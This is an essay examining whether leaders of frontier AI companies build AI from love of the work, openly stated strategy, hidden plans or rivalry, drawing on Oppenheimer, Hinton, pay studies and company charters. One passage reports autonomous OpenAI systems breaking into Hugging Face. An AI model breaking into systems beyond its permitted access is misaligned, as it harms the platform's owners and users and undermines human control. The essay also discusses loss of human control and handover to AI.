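# What motivates the leaders of frontier AI companies: love of building or long-term strategy

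## Who the leaders are and what the dispute is about

A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In 2026 the list usually includes five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, and the former xAI, now the AI unit of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Most of their leaders say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though companies define it differently. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, calls AGI the laboratory's guiding ambition but grants that no definition is universally accepted, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Training and running AI models takes enormous amounts of compute, meaning chips and data-centre capacity. Google owns data centres but also pays SpaceX $920 million a month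 to use about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Teslarati's *Google wants more of SpaceX, reveals Elon Musk*.

Several leaders of these companies warn that the technology could end in catastrophe, even as they compete to build it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace so that safety work could catch up, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). Days later Anthropic released a new version of one of its most powerful models. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The next day Altman told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's coming models would be the smartest thing humanity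 knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

This isn't necessarily a contradiction. A surgeon who warns that an operation may kill the patient, and then operates, is consistent if she thinks doing nothing is worse. Amodei defends himself similarly. He wrote in his September essay that holding back would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, while building too fast would be reckless. But this argument also permits what an ambitious person in his position would want to do anyway, so observers look for other explanations. The dispute is over whether reasons like Amodei's motivate these people or whether they would be building regardless.

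### The six leaders

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, learned to program as a child in St. Louis and left Stanford at 19 to start Loopt, a location-sharing phone app. He came to AI from the business side. He was president of Y Combinator, which funds and coaches start-ups, when he co-founded OpenAI as a research organisation in December 2015, and he became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. The board removed him in November 2023 and he returned five days later, according to Infobae's *Quiénes son Sam Altman y Greg Brockman, fundadores y creadores de ChatGPT* (2026).

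Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, came from software engineering. He dropped out of Harvard and then MIT, and joined the payments company Stripe in 2010 as one of its first employees. In July 2026 he took charge of the ChatGPT product business, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). By late August he was running day-to-day operations, according to a report by The Verge cited in Parekh's *AI* (2026). Altman has said that he and Brockman agree that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differ on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

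Dario Amodei trained as a physicist and earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton. He turned to AI hoping to speed up medical progress after his father died of hepatitis C, a few years before new treatments greatly improved survival, according to The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*. He worked at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, where he became vice-president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of ChatGPT. In December 2020 he left with his sister Daniela and five colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic, according to Expansión's *La paradoja de Dario Amodei* (2026). He took the company public on 19 November 2026, raising about $81 billion.

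Demis Hassabis was a chess prodigy, a video-game designer and a neuroscientist before he co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought the company in 2014. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

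Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, co-founded OpenAI. He left its board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX’s Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it*. Musk has since said that he will rename the unit SpaceXSI, for "super intelligence" (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*). SpaceX now rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own Grok models. Musk reportedly renamed his AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*).

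Mark Zuckerberg started Facebook, now Meta, as a Harvard student in 2004 and is its chief executive. He set up an AI research laboratory there in 2013, and in 2025 he regrouped the company's AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, who founded the data-labelling firm Scale AI. The puzzle applies least to Zuckerberg, because he called doomsday talk about AI irresponsible in 2017 and, unlike Amodei and Altman, has never made catastrophe a main theme.

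The more power a leader has inside his company, the more his wishes explain what it does. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. The Straits Times noted that Anthropic's seven co-founders or a trust control the vote on key matters even after the listing. Hassabis has had a parent company above him since 2014, and Kavukcuoglu reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis's motives would therefore explain less about Google's conduct than Zuckerberg's would about Meta's.

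### Motive, plan and concealment

A motive is what a person wants for its own sake, as distinct from the steps taken to get it. A woman who restores old houses at weekends is motivated by the work itself if she would do it unpaid because she enjoys it. If she would stop once it no longer paid, her motive is money, or whatever she plans to do with the money.

A strategic plan has a long-term goal, ordered steps towards it, and a fallback if a step fails. Someone renovating a house has a strategic plan if she means to mend the roof this year, redo the kitchen next year, and sell in the third year, or rent the house out if prices have fallen by then. Hoping to own a beautiful house some day is an ambition, and hoping to build AGI for the good of humanity is also an ambition without steps and a fallback.

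A homeowner has a hidden plan if its real goal or main steps differ from what she says in public. For example, she might tell her neighbours that she will live there for good, so that they agree to her extension, when she has already arranged to sell the plot to a developer. Keeping quiet about the highest price she would pay for bricks would be ordinary discretion. AI companies often practise that kind of discretion. OpenAI has only now decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and it regards the figures as commercially sensitive, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A firm that withholds such figures may still be pursuing its announced goal. A change of plan doesn't show that the earlier version was a pretence either, since people change their minds.

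People arguing about AI executives often treat three questions as one: what the leader wants, whether he has a plan, and whether he conceals it. Answering one does little to answer the others. For example, Hassabis wrote to his staff in August, "I’ve been working towards AGI my whole life" (quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role*, 2026). He claims a lifelong goal, but he might have held it because he delights in the problem, wants to advance medicine or wants a place in history, and he could have pursued it for decades with a detailed plan or with hardly any.

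Amodei's case also shows that motive and plan are separate. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* reports that, at Anthropic's listing, he traced the company's mission to the loss of his father. He also said he hoped a commercially successful, safety-minded firm would start a "race to the top" in which every laboratory builds safely. His father's disease became treatable too late to save him, and that grief could have led Amodei to a drug company instead. Someone who mainly wanted to beat OpenAI could also have adopted the race to the top, so showing that Amodei follows this plan would not reveal his motive.

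A person may also love building and have an open plan. When he shared the essay on human control, Altman wrote, "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more." The essay outlines a plan as defined above. Its goal is to keep people in control. Its steps are to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, allow that limit to rise as confidence in safety grows, and require proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each new capability threshold. As a fallback, OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. Such statements are easy to publish, so they illustrate the combination but don't prove that he loves building or has a plan.

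Leaders with unflattering motives aren't necessarily hiding them, either. Musk told an investment conference in November that SpaceX was "getting 50 billion a year for 35 billion dollar investments" from its data centres. If profit drives him there, he is open about it, at least with investors. What looks like concealment can also be self-deception. A leader may sincerely believe that the world needs him to build AGI, and believe it partly because he badly wants to build it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning.

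### Four accounts

Most explanations of the leaders' conduct fall under one of four accounts:

- Enjoyment of building: they build AI because they find the work absorbing, and the large claims about humanity's future serve mainly to justify what they would be doing anyway.
- An openly stated plan: they expect someone to build AGI soon, and they follow a strategy, published in their own essays and charters, to make sure that it goes well.
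- A hidden plan: the public strategy covers a different one, whose real goal, such as control of the market or of the technology itself, they keep to themselves.
- Rivalry under competitive pressure: each builds because the others are building, and he minds losing to them more than he minds the risks they all describe.

The accounts do not all answer the same question. Enjoyment and rivalry are mainly claims about what a leader wants, while the other two are about whether he has a plan and whether he is honest about it. Evidence that Altman loves technology therefore does not refute the claim that he has a plan, though people often use it that way. The same account also does not have to fit all six men. The journalist Kevin Roose describes Amodei, Altman and Hassabis as three quite different characters, according to *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026).

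### Why people care which is true

Many of the restraints on these companies are voluntary. The industry signed up to a voluntary safety pact with President Trump in the autumn of 2026, according to a headline on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page. OpenAI has also promised to forgo superintelligence rather than lose control of it, and Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) notes that it wants every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. How reliable such a promise is depends on why the person making it builds AI. A leader carrying out a sincere plan has a reason to keep the promise even when doing so hurts. A leader driven by rivalry will keep it while he believes that his competitors are keeping theirs. A leader who loves the work above all would have to give up what he likes best, so he will be quick to decide that the conditions for stopping have not been met. If a leader has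 a hidden plan, outsiders learn from the promise only what he wants them to think.

Regulators would also have to guard against different things depending on what motivates the leaders. If rivalry drives them, common limits would help even those who privately want to slow down. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, pointed out that Amodei's proposed limits depend on coordination across the industry rather than on Anthropic acting alone. OpenAI similarly argues that shared standards would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind. On the hidden-plan account, the same proposals look like an attempt at regulatory capture, an industry's use of regulation to serve its own interests, for example by keeping out competitors. A legislature that believed this would want to draft the standards without the companies and watch for power gathering in one firm. In September, Altman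 named that concentration of power as one of two ways AI could go very badly, the other being that people lose control of the future to AI. If the leaders build because they enjoy it, there is no secret purpose for disclosure rules to expose, so regulators would need inspectors with the authority to stop work that its builders sincerely think is safe. And if the leaders do follow their stated plans, lawmakers still have to judge whether those plans are good.

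The companies' warnings are the hardest to interpret, because an executive who says that his product may escape human control is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful, which investors may like to hear. The leaders also suspect one another's motives. In November 2026 Wang wrote that society should not accept a handover to AI, and Altman mocked the idea of curing cancer in exchange for life as a pampered "labrador" cared for by machines. Amodei replied that certain AI bosses, whom he did not name, repeat slogans about human control while changing nothing in their products. *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir "céder le libre arbitre humain"* (2026), an AFP report carried by Tahiti Infos, describes the exchange and recalls that Amodei had told the New York Times in February that in vital cases people would really want to hand over to AI.

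If people doubt a speaker's motives, they have less reason to take his word for a warning, but the warning may still be true. In the summer of 2026, autonomous OpenAI systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Whatever Altman's reasons for talking about loss of control, the break-in is evidence about it.

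## The view that they build because they enjoy building

People sometimes continue dangerous work because they find it too interesting to stop, and on this view the leaders of frontier AI companies build for the same reason. The best-known statement of this motive comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory while it built the first atomic bombs. In April 1954 he said, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." A technically sweet idea is one so elegant that a specialist is eager to try it. Oppenheimer added that people argue about what to do with the result only after the technical success.

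### Oppenheimer's remark in its setting

Oppenheimer was testifying at a hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. His accusers alleged, among other things, that he had obstructed work on the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 he had chaired a committee of scientists that unanimously advised the Atomic Energy Commission against an all-out effort to build one. His own lawyer asked him to explain that advice, and he made the remark about sweetness late in his answer, according to the transcript in Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002).

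The committee thought a concerted effort to build the bomb had a better than even chance of success. Its members objected because they thought the world would be worse off with such a weapon, and two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But the only design they had in mind was uncertain and perhaps poor value in damage per dollar. Better ideas arrived by early 1951, many from the physicist Edward Teller. Oppenheimer testified that he could hardly imagine the committee writing in the same tone if it had known in 1949 what it knew by early 1951.

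So he was saying that a good enough design would have softened physicists' moral objections, not just that they enjoy physics. That is an alarming claim about people who build dangerous technology, and it is the version of the view that matters most for AI.

But his own chronology fits this explanation badly. He also testified that after 1949 the committee never again raised the moral and political questions in its reports on the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, a year before the good ideas came, and Oppenheimer recalled that the project was not going well in the autumn of 1950. The objections therefore stopped before the design became technically appealing, so Truman's order explains their end better than the design's appeal does.

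Oppenheimer said that the atomic bomb had gone the same way, and that he did not think anybody had opposed making it. The day before, he had told the board that Los Alamos never worked harder than in the months between Germany's surrender and the bombing of Japan. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb, and Germany's defeat removed that reason. Oppenheimer said they were frantic to have the weapon ready before the war ended, in case it was needed. But scientists absorbed in a nearly finished problem would also have sped up, and we can't tell the two motives apart from his testimony.

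### Hinton's changing answers

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, once explained his work as Oppenheimer had. In 2015, while at Google, he told Nick Bostrom at the Royal Society in London that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher known for warning that people might lose control of advanced AI, asked why, then, he was doing the research. Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

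This is better evidence than most statements of motive, because Hinton said it in conversation, with an awkward smile, when he could have given more respectable reasons. But scientists forgive curiosity in one another more readily than other faults, so it was easy to admit to a room full of them. He also said that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, when he would have been over 120. His answer shows that he let curiosity outweigh a danger he thought remote, whereas several of today's company leaders expect AGI within years.

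Hinton left Google in May 2023. He told the New York Times that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, and the paper added that he does not say that any more. He also said that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years or more away, but no longer thought so. Fortune (2023) reported that, in place of sweetness, he offered "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", which sounds very much like one of the usual arguments he had dismissed eight years earlier.

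Geoffrey Hinton never denied that he had found the work appealing. But once the danger seemed close, he no longer considered that a good enough reason to do it, and he left his job to speak freely about the danger. So the appeal of building had a limit for at least one man who felt it strongly. However, he was 75 by then and had already made his main discoveries, and a chief executive of 41 or 50 would be giving up more.

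More recently, Hinton contrasted AI researchers with the owners of AI companies in an interview with Rogelberg (2026) for *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, a March 2026 article that first ran in another version in August 2025. He said researchers work on whatever problems engage their curiosity and set themselves small goals, such as getting a computer to recognise what is in an image, rather than starting from the question of humanity's future. "For the owners of the companies, what's driving the research is short-term profits," he said.

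Hinton was himself in the first group, the research scientists. He spent ten years at Google, which had bought his company for $44 million, but he never ran one of the giants, so his claim about owners is an outsider's inference. His distinction also limits the enjoyment view, because most of the leaders are closer to the owners than to the scientists. Zuckerberg and Musk are plainly owners. Hassabis and Amodei have been both research scientists and executives, so they belong partly to both groups. Altman fits neither very well, since he was never a research scientist and says he holds no direct stake in OpenAI.

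### What the leaders say of themselves

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run a new agency regulating AI. Altman said that he loved his current job. When Kennedy pressed him on his pay, Altman answered that he earned enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI, and added, "I'm doing this because I love it", according to Fox News.

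The remark about equity mattered because it gave some evidence for the sentiment. Someone who works for almost nothing when he could have had a fortune probably wants something other than money from the work. Three years later that evidence was challenged. During the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, Altman confirmed that he holds an indirect interest in the company through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Tech Brew reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested Altman had misled the Senate. Altman's lawyers complained in a filing about "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". According to the Mendocino Voice, Molo also listed four former colleagues who had testified that Altman lied, misled or deceived them. Altman said that he was not aware of what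 they had said but did not agree.

Altman's 2023 answer was incomplete because it left out his indirect stake, which a senator asking about money would have wanted to know about. But the omission is weak evidence that he works for money. He could have sought a large direct stake years earlier, and he testified that he gave $3.75 million to the nonprofit at its start and passed a multiple of that in equity to early employees. The omission is a stronger reason to doubt what he says about his own motives, and much of the evidence for the enjoyment view comes from leaders describing their own motives.

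At the same Senate hearing, Senator Christopher Coons asked Altman how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to release. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman replied that people get value from the systems, which "makes us happy", but that a big part of the reason for releasing them is to give society time to adapt while the systems are still weak. He thus gave enjoyment as his reason for doing the job and strategy as the company's reason for releasing its products, and both answers could be sincere.

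Altman gave his fullest account in 2025, when the technology analyst Ben Thompson asked him for "the Sam Altman reason" for starting OpenAI, apart from the official ones. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he said that building AGI, if people could also make it a net good, would be "one of the most exciting, interesting, impactful, positive things anybody could ever do". The first two adjectives describe how the work feels, and the last two describe its effect on the world. He also called it the most interesting and "amazing cool thing to work on". He remembered the computers at his primary school as "crazy fun" and had worked in an AI laboratory as an undergraduate, when nothing in the field was working. OpenAI, he said, began as one of six Y Combinator research projects and grew until he was obsessed.

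He also said the early company had no real plan. It had no product, no revenue and no idea for a business, and it was a nonprofit because the founders expected only to publish papers. His rule in life, he said, is to "stumble your way in the dark until you find the light". This fits the view that the founders began with a fascinating problem and worked out the rest later. But the account also suited Altman's interests in 2025. Musk had sued the year before, accusing him of betraying the nonprofit's mission, and Altman can't have planned from the start to turn the charity into a company if he never foresaw one.

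Hassabis talks less about his feelings, but his path through chess, video games and neuroscience fits this view best. DeepMind's early breakthrough was a program that taught itself to play games. DeepMind gave it seven Atari games and no instruction except to improve its score, and it beat every earlier algorithm in six of them, The New Yorker reported. At the same Royal Society meeting where Hinton spoke to Bostrom, Hassabis described DeepMind's mission as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, use it to solve everything else." A sceptic would say that he wants to solve intelligence for its own sake, and that step two, with its artificial scientists working on disease and climate change, serves to make that goal respectable.

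But when Google bought DeepMind, Hassabis's company set two conditions: nobody could use its work for espionage or defence, and an ethics board would oversee the research as it neared its goal. If Hassabis had only wanted a bigger laboratory, he could have taken the money and the computers without either condition.

The other evidence comes from people reporting what executives say in private. In a podcast interview in late 2025, Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, relayed an account of private talks with people at the top of the industry. He said that when pressed on why they were building AI, they fell back on the claim that it was inevitable. Underneath, according to Harris, they had an emotional wish to meet the most intelligent being they would ever encounter, and they found it thrilling to start the fire.

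The remark is close to worthless as proof, though it would be the best evidence for this view if a named chief executive had said it on the record. Outsiders can't tell who spoke, how many people spoke, what they were asked, or whether any of the six leaders was among them. The words passed through at least one other person before they reached the audience, and each teller remembers the striking parts best. Harris also campaigns for restraint on AI and so has a reason to repeat the story. The remark does show that someone well connected believes the enjoyment view, but it can't settle anything about Altman or Amodei.

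### What people give up for work they like

Economists can study people's motives without taking their word for them, by looking at how much money people give up to do a certain kind of work. If a job has an attraction besides pay, an employer can offer less and still fill it.

Scott Stern applied this to scientists in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had several job offers, and compared the offers made to the same person. Employers who let their scientists publish offered about 25% less. The discount doesn't show up when comparing the pay of different researchers, because the ablest tend to get both more freedom to do science and more money.

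A quarter of a salary is a lot for someone just out of a postdoc, so this is good evidence that many scientists want something from science besides pay. They may want enjoyment, but publishing also builds a reputation, which can lead to a better job later. Some of those biologists may have accepted lower pay partly to help their careers, or because they wanted recognition more than the pleasure of laboratory work.

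In *Does Entrepreneurship Pay?* (2000), Barton Hamilton used an American household survey from the 1980s to compare the earnings of self-employed men and employees. Most of the self-employed started with lower earnings, which also grew more slowly. After ten years in business, the median man earned 35% less than he could have expected from a paid job held for the same time. Hamilton found that less able workers moving into self-employment did not explain the gap. He concluded that running one's own business must have large non-financial rewards. Some of the men may also have been too optimistic, or have been hoping for a rare big success, since a few earned far more than employees did.

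These studies provide fairly modest evidence about the leaders of AI companies. Hamilton's median entrepreneur ran an ordinary small business, while Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg are among the very few for whom founding companies paid off enormously. A billionaire who turns down another billion also gives much weaker evidence that he loves the work than a biologist who takes a 25% pay cut, because only the biologist feels the loss. The studies do make it believable that people like Amodei and Hassabis, who both did scientific research before they founded AI companies, chose their field for reasons other than pay. But the studies can't show what those reasons were, or whether they still motivate these men decades later as heads of companies.

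Another difficulty with Hamilton's result is that it might support the love of power about as well as it supports the love of building. People usually describe the non-financial reward of self-employment as being one's own boss, and wanting that is wanting control on a small scale. If this desire explains why a man will earn a third less to run his own shop, it might also explain why someone would rather run an AI company than work in one.

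### Where the view explains the leaders' conduct and where it does not

The view is strongest at explaining why the leaders keep working. None of them needs the salary, and most could retire. Amodei stayed in charge of Anthropic after its listing. Someone who worked only for money would have less reason to continue as he grew richer, while someone absorbed in a problem would have as much reason as he had at the start, and usually better equipment. But someone who wants to win, to rule or to save the world would also have reason to continue. The leaders' persistence is therefore evidence against ordinary greed, but it doesn't show which of the other motives drives them.

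The view also explains how a person might keep building something he fears without being callous. If he enjoys the work, motivated reasoning will make the arguments for carrying on look a little stronger than they are. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has worked on AI and once spent time at Los Alamos, says he often meets AI workers who worry seriously about the harm it may do. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), he writes that their justifications sometimes seem carefully thought out, but too often seem "self-serving or self-deceiving". One senior person at an AI start-up told him there was about an even chance of human extinction. When Nielsen asked why he worked there, he replied that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". That may have been a joke, but taken at face value, it gives comfort as the motive rather than enjoyment of the work.

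This view has more difficulty explaining why someone who loves the work would choose to run a company. Chief executives spend their days dealing with investors, staff and governments, and rarely do research. Amodei left a senior research post at OpenAI to lead his own company. Altman told Thompson that he had wanted to run an AGI research laboratory and had not expected to end up in charge of "a big consumer Internet company". But he also called it the best job in technology, and he has kept it.

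One reply is that building means different things to different people. Altman said that when he left his first start-up he "just wanted an operational job of some sort", and that he took over Y Combinator because its founder persuaded him that it was closer to running a company than to investing. Perhaps he enjoys building organisations. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he explained that he leaves product strategy to a colleague, then said, "I'm really good about not doing the things I don't want to do". If so, the work he keeps for himself suggests what he likes doing, and that autumn it included a series of very large deals for chips and data centres.

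That reply saves the view by making it too broad. If enjoyment includes hiring, deal-making and beating Google as well as solving problems, it can explain almost anything an executive could do. The narrower claim, that the leaders want to be close to the making of the technology, is more useful, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

Fights for control are hard to explain on that narrower claim. Altman testified that Musk had sought a controlling stake in OpenAI or its merger with Tesla, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), and someone who only loved the work could have done it without either. But wanting control doesn't always indicate a different motive. A researcher whose board can dismiss him has a reason to want a friendlier board just so he can keep doing the work. Fights for control are therefore informative about motive only when the person could have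 done the work without control.

Altman faced something close to that choice in November 2023. Three days after OpenAI's board removed him, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. Most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to follow them. The team appeared close to the research laboratory that Altman says he wanted, with a rich parent company and no consumer business to run, but he went back to OpenAI instead. He explained in testimony reported by Quartz (2026) that he had poured years of his life into the company and "was watching it about to be destroyed". His words could reflect attachment to something he had made or to a position he had lost.

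Musk's decision to rent SpaceX's chips to Anthropic and Google also counts against this view, because an engineer who cared most about building the best model would want those chips for himself.

The leaders are also trying to automate the work they are supposed to love. Altman told his interviewer that it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company run by an AI chief executive, and asked when he could hand over to one. People who love their work do not usually look forward to being replaced. Altman might enjoy creating his replacement more than he enjoys his daily tasks, or he might value the scientific discoveries he hopes AI will make. In the second case, he is motivated by a result rather than by enjoyment of the process.

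### The sweet explanation as an excuse

All of this assumes that people who say they work on a problem because it is sweet are describing their motives honestly. Nielsen doubts that this was true of Oppenheimer, who gave the view its slogan. He believes Oppenheimer worked on the bomb partly from genuine fear of the Nazis and partly from personal ambition. After the war, Oppenheimer said that a scientist has to work on such things and that the problem was too sweet, which to Nielsen sounds like "someone looking for self-justification".

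The setting of the remark supports him. In 1954 Oppenheimer had to explain to a board that doubted his loyalty why he had built one weapon and then opposed another. If any scientist would go ahead when the design was sweet, neither choice was strong evidence about him in particular. The excuse makes a decision seem like a reflex. It also flatters the speaker more than admitting to ambition would, because only a gifted person feels the pull of a beautiful problem.

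Others at Los Alamos worked on the same sweet problem but responded differently. Nielsen contrasts Oppenheimer with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the project once it was clear that Germany would not get a bomb, although he didn't expect leaving to affect the project's success. Robert Wilson, who had joined because he feared a German weapon, half thought of leaving when Germany surrendered, but stayed and regretted it. Nielsen calls these portraits caricatures, and three men are too few to generalize from. But Rotblat saw the same physics and did not go ahead, which is enough to show that Oppenheimer's remark doesn't hold for everyone.

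An excuse made afterwards can still be true, and Hinton gave his in 2015, while he was still doing the research. Sweetness probably drew both men in, but Nielsen's reading undermines the idea that it left them no choice or was their only motive. An AI executive who says he simply loves the work may similarly be naming the most likeable of several motives.

### What the view predicts

Leaders' descriptions of themselves prove little, so the view has to be tested against what they do. A leader who builds mainly because he enjoys it should move closer to the research whenever he can do so without losing access to it, even if he has to give up rank. Hassabis appears to have done this when he gave up running Google DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist. Brockman, a software engineer, moved away from the research when he took on OpenAI's products and daily operations.

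If this view is right, a leader will also strongly object to a rule that stops him training his next model, but will hardly mind one that delays the sale of a finished model, because the work he enjoys is already done. A leader who cares about revenue or market share would mind the delay far more. The leader who enjoys building will be generous towards safety work that poses absorbing problems, such as working out what goes on inside a model, and careless about dull measures such as access controls and record-keeping.

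A leader who builds because he enjoys it should mind losing to a rival less than being shut out of the work. If another company pulled far ahead and offered him a senior research post with all the chips he wanted, he should be tempted to take it, even if he had to work under someone else. And if Oppenheimer was right about how technically sweet work affects judgement, the leader's worries about the technology should grow when progress is slow and fade when a promising new method turns up, whether or not the technology has become safer.

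## The view that they follow a plan they have stated openly

Anthropic, OpenAI, Hassabis and Zuckerberg have published most of their reasons for building AI, in charters, essays and open letters that describe what they want from it and how they plan to get it. People who hold this view believe the texts are sincere and explain the companies' conduct better than any motive an outsider could guess. To explain why Amodei trains ever larger models, for example, they would start with the reasons he has published.

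### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) put the chance of broadly human-level AI systems within ten years at more than 10% and said that nobody yet knew how to make them behave well. The company's goal is to get the world through their arrival without a catastrophe.

Anthropic's first step is to build large models itself. It argued that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers confined to small ones would miss both. The next step is to use those models for safety research, such as working out what goes on inside them, and to spread whatever works. The company also tries to find out how hard the safety problem is as it goes, because its fallback depends on the answer.

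Anthropic described three possibilities. If safety turns out to be easy, it will help with misuse and the wider effects on society. If safety is hard but solvable, the company's main job is to find safe ways to train powerful systems and get others to adopt them. If it is essentially impossible, Anthropic will gather the evidence and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions can prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. The company also said it should act as though the worst case might be true until it had enough evidence otherwise.

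Andy Matuschak, in his notes on the essay, found it unpersuasive for two reasons. Anthropic had left out the incentives that its founders, funders and staff have to go faster, and it hadn't explained why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work. Amodei's "race to the top" responds to the second complaint. If a careful company also succeeds commercially, its customers and recruits will begin to expect the same care elsewhere, and rivals will copy it to keep up. But this strengthens the first complaint, because the plan requires Anthropic to win customers.

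By 2026 Amodei was asking governments to do more. In July he called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips for China, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. In September he called for a slower pace of AI development.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter gave the company's goal as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve this. It planned mainly to stay at the cutting edge of AI, because it thought that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Unusually for a company, it said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

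Altman added detail in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay. OpenAI planned to release a series of increasingly powerful systems so that people and governments could adjust while the stakes were fairly low. It would use AI to help humans check more complex AI, and later to help invent better safety methods. Altman wanted independent audits before releases, and thought the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit the growth of computing power used to create new models. If releasing models began to do more harm than good, OpenAI would "significantly change" its approach. A cap on investors' returns and a controlling nonprofit were supposed to make such a change financially possible.

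Altman (2026) restated the strategy in April in *Our principles*. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other laboratories on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". As Euronews (2026) noted, he no longer promises to step aside for another project. He also reserved the right to change the principles and promised to be open about when and why. The November essay on human control pledges never to build superintelligence if that means surrendering control, which is a stricter fallback than anything in the April text.

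### Hassabis and Zuckerberg

Hassabis's two steps, intelligence first and then everything else, were the whole business plan he took to investors in 2010. The plan puzzled them, but he and his co-founders "really meant it", he said in a conversation at Stanford in June 2026 (McDowell, 2026).

Of all the leaders, Demis Hassabis has the strongest evidence of having followed a planned sequence of steps. DeepMind began with games because they are self-contained and have a clear score. Its first system could not win a point at Pong for months, and Hassabis wondered whether the company was ten or twenty years too early. After Pong came other Atari games, and then Go, which players win more by intuition about patterns than by calculation. When DeepMind's program beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it also found strategies that no human had used. Hassabis says he had been waiting for AI to produce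 a new idea before applying it to science, and DeepMind started AlphaFold as soon as the team got home. It later gave away predicted structures for about 200 million proteins. Hassabis gave this account afterwards, and people tidy such stories, but the dates of the projects support it.

The safety half of Hassabis's plan went worse. According to VandeHei, he had expected scientists and world leaders to govern the laboratory that built AI, and the public to see the AI only once the big problems were solved. Instead, his company ended up in a commercial race. At Davos in January 2026, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked him whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes him as replying "I think so" and recalling his old dream that scientists would collaborate as AGI got close.

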